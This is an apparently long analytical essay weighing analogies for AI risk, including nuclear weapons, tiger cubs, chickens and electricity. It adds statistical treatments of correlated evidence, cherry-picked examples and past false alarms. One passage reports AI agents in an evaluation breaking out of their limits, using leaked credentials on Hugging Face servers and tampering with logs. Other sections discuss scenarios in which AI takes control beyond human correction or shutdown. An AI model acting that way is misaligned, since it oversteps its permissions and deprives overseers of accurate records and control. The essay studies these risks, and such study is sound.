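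Other researchers look to nuclear history for warnings. After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and some researchers conclude that an AI agreement that preserves one country's lead will fail for the same reason. Another study in the review notes that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite very tight security, and concludes that a leading AI team could not count on secrecy to give it time for last-minute safety work. Nuclear history also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, since serious people in the 1940s considered giving up national control of the bomb.

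On this view, even a failed analogy can be informative, because researchers who work out why an inspection system for uranium would not work for software learn something about software. Hatz also notes that scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a description of AI competition as a whole, because AI has many uses besides weapons.

The review acknowledges that there was only one nuclear age, that nobody can rerun it with different decisions, and that the surviving records may be biased. The most relevant period also keeps changing. Early papers covered the years after the discovery of fission, while more recent ones cover treaties and inspections. AI may be advancing faster than the research.

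These uses are mostly about what to do if AI is dangerous. The works in the review recommend ways to govern AI or reduce its risks, so they tend to take the danger as a premise. A reader could find all of them useful and still not know how likely a catastrophe is.

### A more capable species

Hinton also compares AI to a species that outgrows its rivals. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports a talk in which he predicted that AI would become much more intelligent than people, who would no longer be "the only beings around". Contemporary Quotations' *Hinton and AI* (2025) records a blunter version from the previous August: "If it’s not going to parent me, it’s going to replace me." He has also reportedly said that anyone who wants to know what it is like not to be the cleverest around should "ask a chicken", a line that appears in AQ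 (2025), in *We Built the Tiger Cub. Now What?*

The chicken's argument is:

1. Future AI may be more intelligent than humans, as humans are more intelligent than other animals.
2. Humans came to decide the fate of other species because their intelligence let them reshape the world for their own purposes, and those purposes mostly ignored what was good for the other species.
3. Therefore AI may come to decide the fate of humans.

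The most damaging difference is that chickens did not design humans. They had no influence over what people would want, whereas developers are trying to decide what AI systems will want, or at least what they will do. If the developers succeed, the second premise no longer applies, however intelligent the systems become.

Hinton replies that humans became loyal to their own group and cruel to others because groups of their ancestors competed and fought for millions of years. AI companies are now competing to build the most capable system, and he expects that to produce beings that "aren't nice" to us. The parallel is imperfect, because companies also compete for customers, who don't want a product that harms them. But customers can only punish harm they can see, and the example of the deer and the orange tiger illustrates the same limit.

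Hinton also thinks people can still make AI systems that care about them, although he complains that hardly anyone is putting much effort into it. He compares AI to a parent, who is more capable than a helpless child but looks after it. So by his own account, greater intelligence alone does not determine the outcome. The argument also needs the premise that developers will fail to make AI care or to keep it under control, and the chicken analogy does not support that premise.

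Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, objects to the word "beings". According to Lichtenberg, he says researchers are creating interactive fiction, trained to predict the language of actual beings. Sinha (2026) similarly argues in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that the panic over rogue minds and the utopian hype rest on equally broken metaphors.

The argument requires AI to act but not to have experiences, so this objection does not seriously weaken it. In one of Sinha's own examples, AI agents got past the barriers around them during an evaluation, used leaked credentials to reach servers at the AI company Hugging Face, and tampered with logs. Sinha may be right to object to calling this "rogue agency", but whoever had to secure the servers faced the same problem whatever people called it.

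The objection leaves open the harder question of whether AI would be as persistent as humans, who pursued their purposes for generations against whatever got in the way. A system that breaks out of a test may have no purpose that lasts beyond the test. The incident shows that AI can act outside the limits people set, but not that it would go on resisting them.

### Barnett's golden retriever

In 2024 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that people should largely stop relying on comparisons like these. He listed ten, including octopuses, the sorcerer's apprentice, an engineered virus and the *Terminator* films. He said people pick such analogies for the images they evoke and then treat them as arguments. In his view, this makes audiences think somebody has a detailed model of how AI will behave, when often nobody does.

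Barnett asked why Cotra had chosen a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been equally valid, to show how easy it is to produce the opposite analogy. People raise retrievers too, and hardly anybody worries about how the dogs will behave as adults. He accepted that the chimpanzee analogy shows an AI system could turn out badly despite a good upbringing, but denied that it shows this is likely.

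Barnett made the same point about evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet people use contraception, and Yudkowsky and others take this as a warning that an AI system may not adopt the goal its developers train it towards. Barnett asked why they didn't compare training to one person's learning over a lifetime. Stone Age people and modern people each learned from scratch in their own surroundings, so the difference between them is not an example of one trained mind changing its behaviour in new circumstances.

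Barnett then offered a friendly picture of his own, in which AI systems enter human society from the start, learn its concepts and work alongside everyone else. A critic objected that this made readers think of children, who rarely grow up to destroy the world. Barnett replied that he had said beforehand he meant it as a picture, not an argument. The exchange somewhat supports him, since a few friendly sentences were enough to make a critic object to their associations.

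Some replies defended the chimpanzee analogy on the grounds that people have domesticated very few species, and only over a long time, so the retriever is arguably the more selective choice. Barnett responded that nobody breeds chimpanzees for good behaviour, whereas developers do select AI systems for it. Both points seem right. Retrievers are safer than chimpanzees largely because of breeding, so the question is whether training an AI system is more like breeding an animal or taming one, which researchers can study directly.

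Others replied that extrapolating from today's AI is no better. It is also a comparison, since nobody can examine a system that doesn't exist yet. It may be a riskier one, because it encourages people to assume that what works now will keep working, whereas people who call AI an alien at least admit their ignorance. Barnett doubted that the word conveys ignorance, since "alien" brings to mind a fairly specific creature, often one bent on extermination. People can experiment on today's systems, though, which gives those systems one advantage over aliens as a guide.

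The most sensible reply was that critics should judge the point somebody is making, not the thing they compare AI to. This is close to Bartha's view that no analogy is good or bad in general. Barnett largely agreed, but said that in his experience people object more readily to comparing AI with domestic animals than with aliens. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also accepted that analogies are weak evidence and should count for less than proper models.

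Barnett's criticism seriously weakens the cub analogy as evidence that a disaster is probable. It matters less if the analogy is meant to show that good behaviour in testing is not enough, because one counterexample can support that point.

### Four different questions

In Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the question is "Is artificial intelligence normal?" This is really several questions, and the answer could be yes to some and no to others:

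- How fast will AI spread through the economy?
- What will happen to people's jobs and skills?
- How much harm will people do with AI?
- Will humans keep control of AI?

People on both sides separate these questions when they write at length. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay discusses the speed of AI's effects, the role of labour and catastrophic risk in different parts. Hendrycks and colleagues treat rivalry between states, terrorism and loss of control as three different threats. People tend to mix the questions together when they need a short comparison for a podcast.

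Longer criticism can also run these questions together. oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but that the real question is whether AI might do more than any earlier technology to transform what it means to be human. She is right to ask a different question, but hers is so broad that it is hard to say what would count as a no. She also objects to inferring that AI is continuous with past technologies from the claim that its effects arrive gradually. That objection is easier to use, because the claim about gradual effects answers the first question on the list but leaves the fourth open.

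The Institute for Law & AI's survey gives some independent support for separating the questions. It lists both "the new electricity" and nuclear weapons under how people use AI, and "tool", "animal" and "next evolutionary stage or successor" under how people relate to AI. On that classification, the lion cub analogy competes with the idea that AI is just a tool, not with the electricity analogy.

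The table places each comparison against the question it bears on most.

| Comparison | Cluster | Main question | What it suggests about control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Reassuring | Speed of adoption | Very little, except that people may have time to prepare |
| Calculators | Reassuring | Jobs and skills | Nothing |
| Past panics | Reassuring | None directly, since it is about how far to trust warnings | At most, a reason to give less weight to warnings |
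| Normal technology | Reassuring | Speed, jobs and control | People can keep control by limiting AI's power |
| Young predators | Alarming | Control | Good behaviour in a weak system may not last |
| Nuclear weapons | Alarming | Harm people do with AI | Rivalry may lead states to risk losing control |
| A more capable species | Alarming | Control | A more intelligent AI could decide what happens to humans |

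Several apparent conflicts disappear once the comparisons are in separate rows. Suppose hospitals, courts and builders take forty years to adopt AI, as factories did with electric motors, but by then AI systems run most of the economy and nobody can switch them off. The electricity comparison would have been right about the speed of adoption, and the species comparison would have been right about the loss of control. The opposite is also possible, with AI spreading in five years and people staying in charge throughout.

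The analogies to calculators and nuclear weapons don't conflict either. Schools might handle AI very well while a terrorist uses it to design a virus. The alarming side has an analogy for the harm people do with AI, but the reassuring side has hardly any.

The electricity analogy has some bearing on control. AI systems could gain power because people hand it to them, one department at a time, or because the systems take it, for example by breaking into computers. Slow adoption, like electricity's, would delay the handover but might do little to stop systems from taking power. So somebody who mainly fears a gradual handover should give the analogy some weight, although it mostly suggests that the handover would come later.

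The normal-technology thesis still conflicts with the two comparisons with living things when they are applied to the same systems. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay rejects treating AI as "akin to a separate species" and argues that people can keep it as a tool under their control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Hinton thinks people are making beings that will outgrow them.

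The forecasters have a related disagreement. Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress speeds up sharply once AI automates AI research, in the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. The two teams later wrote a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that alignment is unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems by itself, but disagree about how capable AI will become and how soon. Kokotajlo's team expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, perhaps reaching superintelligence, while Narayanan and Kapoor's team expects gradual economic growth. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project says the biggest disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, which it expects to begin within two to ten years and to overturn any list of things AI cannot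 do.

That disagreement is about a cause of losing control, though. Someone could accept the forecast of self-improvement and still think people will keep the results under control, so the debate should be about whether people will lose control.

### The claim in dispute

Hinton's estimates show why the wording needs care, because they give similar probabilities for different events. Fortune reports that he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI displacing and wiping out humans. Lichtenberg gives the same range for human extinction within 30 years. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) reports that he estimated a 20 percent chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years. A catastrophe could kill millions of people without causing extinction, and people could cause one by using an AI system that does exactly what they tell it to.

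A version that fits the surviving conflict is:

- **Claim:** At some time before the end of 2050, one or more AI systems will hold enough power to decide humanity's future, and no group of people will be able to correct them or shut them down.
- **Denial:** At every time before the end of 2050, either no AI systems will hold that much power or some group of people will still be able to correct them or shut them down.

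Exactly one of these must be true, so their probabilities add up to 100 percent. The year 2050 is somewhat arbitrary, but it allows time for much of a slow adoption to take place, and it falls well after the date by which the AI Futures Project expects self-improvement to begin. Without a date, the denial could never be confirmed, because what it denies could still happen later.

The claim leaves out many bad outcomes. It would not be made true by a terrorist using AI to start a pandemic, a dictator ruling through obedient AI systems, or half the world losing its jobs to software that anybody could turn off. The Hugging Face incident does not make it true either, since those agents had far less power than the claim describes. Anyone mainly worried about these outcomes needs a different claim and different analogies.

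The claim would also be true if AI systems became kind and capable guardians whom nobody could overrule, because humans would have lost control of them. Some people would welcome that outcome. Hinton calls being the AI's babies "the only good outcome". Narayanan, who objects even to aligned AI systems running companies, would presumably disagree.

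## How much the agreement within a cluster is worth

Someone who cites four reassuring comparisons, or three alarming ones, is relying partly on their agreement with each other. Most of the reassuring comparisons barely address the claim that people will lose control of AI by 2050, but suppose for now that they count against it. How far four of them should move someone who starts undecided depends mostly on whether one mistake could have produced all four.

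### When agreement counts

The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt called a result "robust" if people can reach it by several independent routes. His 1981 essay on the idea, reprinted in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science* (Soler, Trizio and colleagues, 2012), describes four steps: collecting different ways of reaching a result, looking for what stays the same, working out what that sameness depends on, and explaining the cases where it breaks down. People who argue from a cluster of analogies usually stop once they see that the conclusions match.

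Wimsatt's essay opens by quoting the ecologist Richard Levins: "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies." Independence is hard to achieve, as Wimsatt's main example illustrates. Group selection is the idea that evolution can favour traits because they help one group do better than others. By 1978 biologists had published a dozen mathematical models of it, and nearly all implied that it would matter only in rare conditions. But when Michael Wade bred flour beetles in the laboratory, group selection was strong enough to overwhelm individual selection in the opposite direction.

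Wade reexamined the models and found five simplifying assumptions. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. Each assumption was unrealistic and made group selection look weaker than it was. For example, the modellers assumed that groups could differ in how long they lasted but not in how fast they reproduced.

Some of these modellers were sympathetic to group selection, so bias against it can't be the whole explanation. Wimsatt blames a habit of thinking of groups as mere collections of individuals. People who compare AI to older technologies, or to animals, could share a similar habit without arguing in bad faith.

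Epidemiologists have a practical version of the problem, because they often can't run the experiment they would like, such as assigning people to smoke for decades. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, set minimum conditions for combining different kinds of study:

- There are at least two approaches, and their main biases are different and unrelated.
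- The approaches address the same causal question.
- Researchers allow for differences in how long, and when, people were exposed to the supposed cause.
- Researchers state the main biases of each approach.
- Where they can, they also state which way each bias pushes, and ideally some push in opposite directions.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. If one method tends to exaggerate an effect and another tends to understate it, but both still detect it, bias is a poor explanation for their agreement.

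Lawlor and colleagues also describe agreement that should not count. Running several statistical adjustments on one set of data is not triangulation, since all of them inherit the same measurement errors and unrecorded differences between people. Studies with very different designs, such as a drug trial and a genetic study, can share a flaw too. Statins lower LDL cholesterol, and certain gene variants lower it by acting on the same biological path. If that path also affects heart disease in some other way, both studies will wrongly attribute the whole effect to cholesterol. Analogies as different as a dynamo and a pocket calculator could likewise share a flaw.

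*A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* adds that researchers should choose their approaches in advance, so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. People who argue about AI mostly gather their analogies afterwards, which raises the separate problem of one-sided selection.

### The assumption behind each cluster

The most likely shared flaw in the reassuring cluster is the assumption that AI will remain a tool that people direct, and in the alarming cluster, the assumption that AI will act as an agent with its own aims. A system has aims in this sense if it keeps working towards some result and finds ways around obstacles, whether or not it has feelings.

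Either assumption may be true, and it is a flaw only if it is false. A reader can test whether an analogy depends on one of these assumptions by supposing the assumption is false and checking whether the reason for the outcome in the source case still applies to AI.

If AI systems come to have aims of their own, the calculator analogy fails, because people kept control of calculators without having to overcome any resistance. The electricity analogy fails as evidence about control for the same reason. It remains some evidence about how quickly AI would be adopted, since a hospital would still have to work with old equipment and satisfy a regulator, whatever the AI's aims were.

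The argument from past panics is about the people who raise alarms, but it too depends on what they were warning about. Coffee, printing presses and computers never pursued goals, so at most the record shows how reliable people are when they warn about passive things. It may be a poor guide to their warnings about something that does pursue goals.

Part of the normal-technology thesis holds even if AI systems have aims. Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a tool, but they also argue for limiting the power that people give it. A company can withhold its bank passwords from a system whether or not the system has aims, though this would be harder if the system were trying to get them.

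If AI never has aims of its own, the tiger cub analogy fails, because a tiger without drives would pose almost no danger. The comparison with humans and other species also fails, since humans came to dominate by pursuing their own purposes. Gary Marcus, who describes AI as interactive fiction, is in effect attacking the assumption that AI has such aims.

The nuclear comparison still holds if AI has no aims of its own, because bombs have no aims either and rivalry between states made them dangerous anyway. But the only concern about control it then supports is that rival governments might take reckless risks.

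The two assumptions can't both be true of the same system at the same time, but both could be false. For example, an AI agent might pursue a goal stubbornly for an afternoon but have no goal once the task ends.

### Counting correlated sources

Statisticians have a standard way to discount sources that tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose *n* sources each estimate some quantity, with errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they are identical. Then the sources together are worth this many independent ones:

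effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The formula comes from the variance of the average of the estimates. If each estimate has an error variance of *v*, the average of *n* independent estimates has a variance of *v/n*. If each pair of errors has a positive correlation *r*, the variance of the average rises to (*v/n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). The effective number is the number of independent estimates whose average would have the same variance.

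Four sources with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 4 ÷ 2.8, or about 1.4 independent ones. A hundred are worth about 1.66, and adding more can never bring the total above 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) likewise found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. They focused mostly on normally distributed errors, which they thought would often be a reasonable approximation.

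Tests of AI systems give an idea of how large the discount can be. Developers often use a panel of language models to grade answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with the 99.99 percent expected if the judges were independent.

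In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied three leading models, each from a different company, as graders. Each was over 90 percent accurate on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only about 1.4 independent graders. Models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company did. These results are about graders, not analogies, but they suggest that analogies that look independent may not be.

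The formula fits analogies less well. It treats every pair of sources as equally correlated, but the electricity analogy overlaps with the normal-technology thesis far more than with the argument from panics. Hossain and colleagues also found that the average correlation can hide whether errors are shared by the whole panel or concentrated in a few members, which matters because the two kinds of error have different effects. And nobody can measure *r* for two analogies about the future of AI the way Kohli could for two models, because there will be only one outcome to check them against, and it hasn't happened yet.

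Another limitation of the formula is that one more agreeing source always helps at least slightly. That can't be right if the agreement itself has become suspicious.

### A shared flaw, with numbers

A different model allows for one mistake biasing every analogy in the cluster. Suppose each analogy has a 0.8 probability of being reassuring if people will keep control of AI, and a 0.4 probability if they won't. One reassuring analogy then has a likelihood ratio of 2. Four independent ones have a combined ratio of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16, which would raise an undecided person's confidence that people will keep control from 50 percent to 94 percent.

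Now add a probability of 0.3 that a shared flaw makes every analogy point to reassurance regardless. All four can agree either because of the flaw or because, without it, each happened to point that way:

- If reassurance is right, the probability that all four agree is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8⁴ = 0.587.
- If reassurance is wrong, it is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4⁴ = 0.318.

The likelihood ratio is 0.587 ÷ 0.318, or about 1.85, so the undecided person should move only to 65 percent. The table gives the results for other numbers of analogies. The last column starts from even odds.

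| Analogies, all agreeing | Ratio if independent | Ratio with a possible shared flaw | Probability of the flaw, given the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.48 | 42% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.82 | 52% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.91 | 60% |
| 4 | 16 | 1.85 | 66% |
| 5 | 32 | 1.72 | 72% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.25 | 89% |

The ratio peaks at three analogies and then falls, because each further analogy that agrees also makes the flaw more probable, and after the third this outweighs the evidence the analogy adds. Analogies with the flaw always agree. Without it, imperfect analogies should sometimes disagree even when reassurance is right. Four would all be right only 41 percent of the time, and ten only 11 percent.

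Some disagreement can therefore strengthen a case. Suppose three of the four analogies point to reassurance and one to alarm. This rules out the flaw, which would have made all four agree. The likelihood ratio is then 2 × 2 × 2 × (0.2 ÷ 0.6), or about 2.7, so three out of four is better evidence for reassurance than four out of four.

In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) found the same pattern in police line-ups. They used experimental estimates of how often witnesses pick out a guilty or an innocent suspect, and added a 1 percent chance that the police had run a biased line-up, in which 90 percent of witnesses would choose the suspect, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks at three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95 percent. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous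 witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

The Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, had a rule that seems to anticipate this. If its judges unanimously found a defendant guilty of a capital crime, they had to acquit. The Talmud's explanation is that the court must leave time for someone to find new points for the defence. Gunn and colleagues think the rule also makes statistical sense, because when 23 judges all agree, something may be wrong with the proceedings.

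### Which results survive other numbers

The 0.8, the 0.4 and the 0.3 are made up, so nobody should quote 1.85 as the value of the reassuring cluster. But some of the results hold for a wide range of numbers, and we can identify which ones.

The chance of a shared flaw limits how much a cluster's agreement is worth. Suppose there is a probability *f*, the same whichever side is right, of a flaw that makes every analogy in the cluster reassuring. Perfect agreement then has a probability of at most 1 if reassurance is right and at least *f* if it is wrong, so its likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/*f*. If *f* is 0.3, the limit is about 3.3, however many analogies there are and however good each one is. Anyone who gives the agreement a likelihood ratio of 16 must therefore believe that the chance of a shared flaw is no higher than about 6 percent.

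As the number of analogies grows, the ratio still eventually falls back towards 1, provided that each analogy has some chance of pointing the wrong way when reassurance is right.

The number of analogies at which the ratio peaks depends on the assumed chance of a shared flaw. If that chance is 10 percent, the ratio peaks at 3.8, with four analogies. If it is 1 percent, the peak comes at six analogies, and four give a ratio of nearly 12, not far below the 16 that independence would give. So it would be unwise to tell a sceptic that the fourth analogy has weakened the case. It is much safer to say that four analogies are worth far less than 16, unless there is good reason to think a shared flaw very unlikely.

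A possible shared flaw limits the value of agreement even among better analogies. Suppose each analogy pointed to reassurance 90 percent of the time when reassurance was right and 30 percent of the time when it was wrong. If four independent analogies all pointed to reassurance, they would multiply the odds that it was right by 81. With a 30 percent chance of a shared flaw that made all four point to reassurance either way, they would multiply those odds by only about 2.5.

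A more important simplification, which favours the people using the analogies, is that the model treats the flaw as equally likely whichever side is right. But the assumption that AI will remain a tool is more likely to be mistaken in a world where people lose control of it. Gunn and colleagues consider a similar case. Laboratory tests suggest that a Roman pot came from Britain, but a few potteries used a process that makes the test come back positive wherever the pot was made. After many positive results, confidence in a British origin falls back towards 50 percent. If 80 percent of the pots made with that process are British, it settles at 80 percent instead.

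For AI, the adjustment weakens the evidence from the reassuring cluster. If the chance of the flaw is 20 percent when reassurance is right and 40 percent when it is wrong, the ratio for four agreeing analogies drops from 1.85 to about 1.3. For seven it is about 0.9, so unanimous reassurance is slight evidence for alarm. The alarming cluster is weakened in the same way, because its assumption that AI has its own aims is more likely to be mistaken if people will keep control.

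Another simplification has the opposite effect. The model assumes that every analogy shares the flaw, but the normal-technology thesis, at least, partly avoids it. If only the electricity and calculator analogies depended on the tool assumption, and the other two were independent of it and of each other, the four would be worth 1.82 × 2 × 2, or about 7. In the alarming cluster, three analogies are worth 1.9 if all depend on AI having aims, and 3.6 if the nuclear comparison is independent. The test for dependence therefore affects the answer more than the exact probabilities do, and a critic can dispute it without arithmetic.

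Agreement within a cluster is still worth something. In *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, Lehtinen (2024) distinguishes between raising confidence in a result a little and making it high. Agreement among models can raise confidence a little even if the models are not fully independent. High confidence requires showing independence for every false assumption, and nobody has done that for either set of analogies.

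### Better additions than another analogy

Shelley (1999), in *Reasoning by multiple analogies*, advises people not to multiply sources beyond necessity. He discusses a logic textbook's example of a laundry that has ruined one person's shirt. According to the textbook, the warning becomes much stronger if the laundry has ruined shirts belonging to several friends. Shelley would rather find out why the shirt was ruined. If the laundry uses a bleach that makes colours run, you learn more from one ruined shirt with a known cause than from five whose cause is unknown. For example, you learn that a white shirt might be safe.

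Similarly, a fifth example of a technology that stayed under human control would add little. It would be more useful to know why the first four stayed under control. If it was because they had no aims, the next thing to study is whether AI systems develop aims, which more history of electrification won't help us learn.

In one case from physics, extra analogies may test a shared assumption. Black holes should give off a faint glow called Hawking radiation, which nobody can detect, so researchers set up fluids that trap sound as a black hole traps light, and look for a similar effect. *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016) gives a probabilistic model of the reasoning. In this model, for the fluids to be evidence about black holes, the two must share an assumption as well as matching equations. Here the assumption is that physics at extremely high frequencies makes little difference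 to the radiation. A successful experiment supports the assumption in one kind of fluid, which makes it more believable for black holes. Experiments with other kinds of fluid add further support, but less and less. *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (2018) argues instead that such experiments can confirm only the model of the fluid.

The AI analogies are weaker on either view. If a laboratory fluid had failed to produce the effect, that would have counted against the assumption, but however the history of the dynamo had turned out, we could not learn from it whether AI will have aims.

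Shelley does allow an extra source if it serves a separate purpose, such as making up for a disanalogy in another. The archaeologist Gary Haynes, for example, drew on both wolves and modern elephant culls to work out how people of the Clovis culture hunted mammoths. The reassuring cluster lacks a source that has its own aims and still stays under control. Barnett's golden retriever is such a source, although its good behaviour owes much to breeding. The comparison is reassuring even though it shares the alarming side's assumption that AI has aims of its own, so the reassurance can't come from the idea that AI is only a tool. The nuclear comparison plays a similar role for the alarming side, because it suggests danger without assuming that the technology wants anything.

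## Correcting for how the analogies were chosen

A cluster of analogies can mislead even if every analogy in it is sound, because somebody chose which ones to include. Scott Alexander discusses this problem in a 2024 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, about people who use old fears of coffee to dismiss fears of AI. He compares their reasoning to arguing that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly thought halibut weren't fish.

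Alexander tries several ways to rescue the argument. People might mean that most technologies turn out to be safe, but they make the same argument about overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. They might offer the example only to make an opponent less certain, but few opponents are certain, and nobody should feel more hopeful about winning the lottery after hearing about a past winner.

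The coffee story could also be a reminder of many similar panics, such as those over marijuana and violent video games. That would be better evidence, but people have also worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin. The reminder supports the reassuring view only if needless panics are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander doubts that anybody has shown this or could show it.

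Alexander then finds the same fault on his own side. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who warns about the technology's dangers, has used the story of Rutherford dismissing atomic power, and Alexander used to consider it a helpful warning against calling superintelligence impossible. He now admits it has the same form as the coffee argument, since experts were wrong to call atomic power impossible but right about perpetual motion machines.

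How much an example should change your mind depends on how the speaker found it. Alexander imagines someone arguing that Russia will defeat Ukraine because it has good tanks. If a war has a hundred aspects as important as tanks, each of two evenly matched armies will be ahead on many. A speaker who went looking for Russian advantages has shown you only that at least one exists, which you could have guessed. If the speaker came across the fact by chance, it is more like a random draw from the hundred, and so is slight evidence that Russia will win.

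### Four comparisons out of twenty

Suppose there are 20 known analogies for AI, all equally good, and you want to know whether 14 of them are reassuring or only 6. Someone shows you four, and all four are reassuring.

If the four reassuring analogies were chosen at random from the twenty, they are strong evidence that 14 of the twenty are reassuring rather than 6. Of the 4,845 ways to choose four analogies from twenty, 1,001 contain only reassuring ones if 14 are reassuring, but only 15 do if 6 are. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 67.

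If an advocate picked the four reassuring analogies, they are not evidence. Both pools contain at least four such analogies, so a determined advocate would have found four in either one, and the likelihood ratio is 1.

Usually you don't know how somebody chose their examples. Let *s* be the probability that they searched for reassuring ones, and otherwise assume they drew at random. Then:

likelihood ratio = (*s* + (1 − *s*) × 1001/4845) ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) × 15/4845)

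If *s* is 50 percent, the ratio is about 1.2. Even if *s* is only 10 percent, the ratio falls from 67 to about 2.8. A small chance of searching therefore removes most of the analogies' value as evidence. A small chance of a shared flaw had a similar effect, but here nothing is wrong with any of the four comparisons.

Hearing from the other side doesn't solve the problem. If an opponent replies with three alarming comparisons, either pool could have supplied those too, since one contains six alarming comparisons and the other fourteen. After both speeches, you still know only that both kinds of comparison exist.

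A longer list of analogies can help only if one of the possible pools of cases is too small to fill it. For example, an advocate who produced seven good reassuring comparisons would rule out a pool that contained only six. But history offers so many cases that advocates on either side are unlikely to run out. Asking them how they searched and which cases they rejected is more informative.

When people pick analogies to support a conclusion, the number they find is nearly worthless as evidence, but this does not refute any of the analogies. Someone who went looking for a slow technology and found electricity may still be right about why it was slow, and a critic can check whether that reason applies to AI. After the correction, agreement among the analogies adds little support, but each keeps whatever support its own reasoning gives.

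### Two surveys of past alarms

One remedy is to collect past alarms systematically and count how many were false. Two teams of researchers have tried this and got very different results.

Green (2011), in *The Global Warming Alarm*, describes a study with J. Scott Armstrong, another forecasting researcher. They searched the literature and asked experts for past situations that resembled the warnings about global warming. They received 71 suggestions and kept the 26 that met three criteria:

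- The alarm came from forecasts that human activity would damage the physical environment and cause a human catastrophe.
- Experts, politicians and the media endorsed it.
- People called for strong action.

The list of 26 forecasts begins with Thomas Malthus's 1798 warning that population would outgrow the food supply and ends with a 2008 forecast linking mobile phone towers to cancer. Green and Armstrong judged that none of them was accurate. Governments had acted on 23, and the two researchers thought the action did harm in 20 of those cases.

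*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, examines 88 cases that critics had called false alarms, most of them taken from a few books. Hansen and Tickner compared each case with scientific reviews by bodies such as the World Health Organization or, where there were none, with national reviews and journal articles. They agreed with the critics in only four cases.

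| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The most expensive of the four was probably swine flu. In January 1976 a new strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. The strain resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, so President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole American population. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the programme after about 40 million vaccinations because of a possible link with a rare neurological disease.

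In the saccharin case, American regulators required warning labels because the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats, apparently by a mechanism that doesn't matter in humans. The other false alarms were a delay in approving irradiated food and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner think several of these decisions were reasonable at the time.

### Why the surveys disagree

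Each team's criteria for including cases are part of the explanation. Green and Armstrong asked for examples of alarms, so their list leaves out dangers that did great harm before anyone raised an alarm. They also considered only environmental damage caused by humans, which excludes natural epidemics such as swine flu.

Hansen and Tickner included only warnings that somebody had called false, so true warnings that nobody disputed are missing. Four out of 88 is therefore closer to the rate at which accusations of a false alarm hold up by their standards than to the rate at which warnings turn out to be false. They also conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers, but this compares two selected lists. The missed dangers they have in mind come largely from an earlier volume in the same series, whose case studies were all missed dangers.

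The teams also define a false alarm differently. Green and Armstrong judged whether the forecast was wrong, which it could be even if there was some danger. Hansen and Tickner counted an alarm as false only if regulators had acted on it and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which they put at 67 to 95 percent, that the suspected risk did not exist. Under their definition, the scare about the MMR vaccine and autism isn't a false alarm, even though large studies found no link, because no regulator had restricted the vaccine.

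Both teams cite the same American research programme on acid rain but reach opposite verdicts, which shows how much a verdict can depend on a definition. Green and Armstrong (2014), in *Forecasting global climate change*, write that the programme found little environmental damage and no harm to people, and they call the alarm false. Hansen and Tickner call the risk real, citing the programme's 1996 conclusion that acid had damaged some sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern United States. The teams may not disagree about the facts at all, since damage to a few forests is both real and much less than some people feared.

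The teams treat unsettled cases in opposite ways too. Green and Armstrong tend to count a forecast as wrong if nobody has confirmed the harm, whereas Hansen and Tickner refuse to call an alarm false until somebody has more or less ruled the harm out. With 32 unsettled cases out of 88, the choice matters a great deal:

- Counting only the four accepted cases, 5 percent of the alarms were false.
- Adding the 32 unsettled cases makes it 41 percent.
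- Adding the 11 alarms on which regulators never acted makes it 53 percent.

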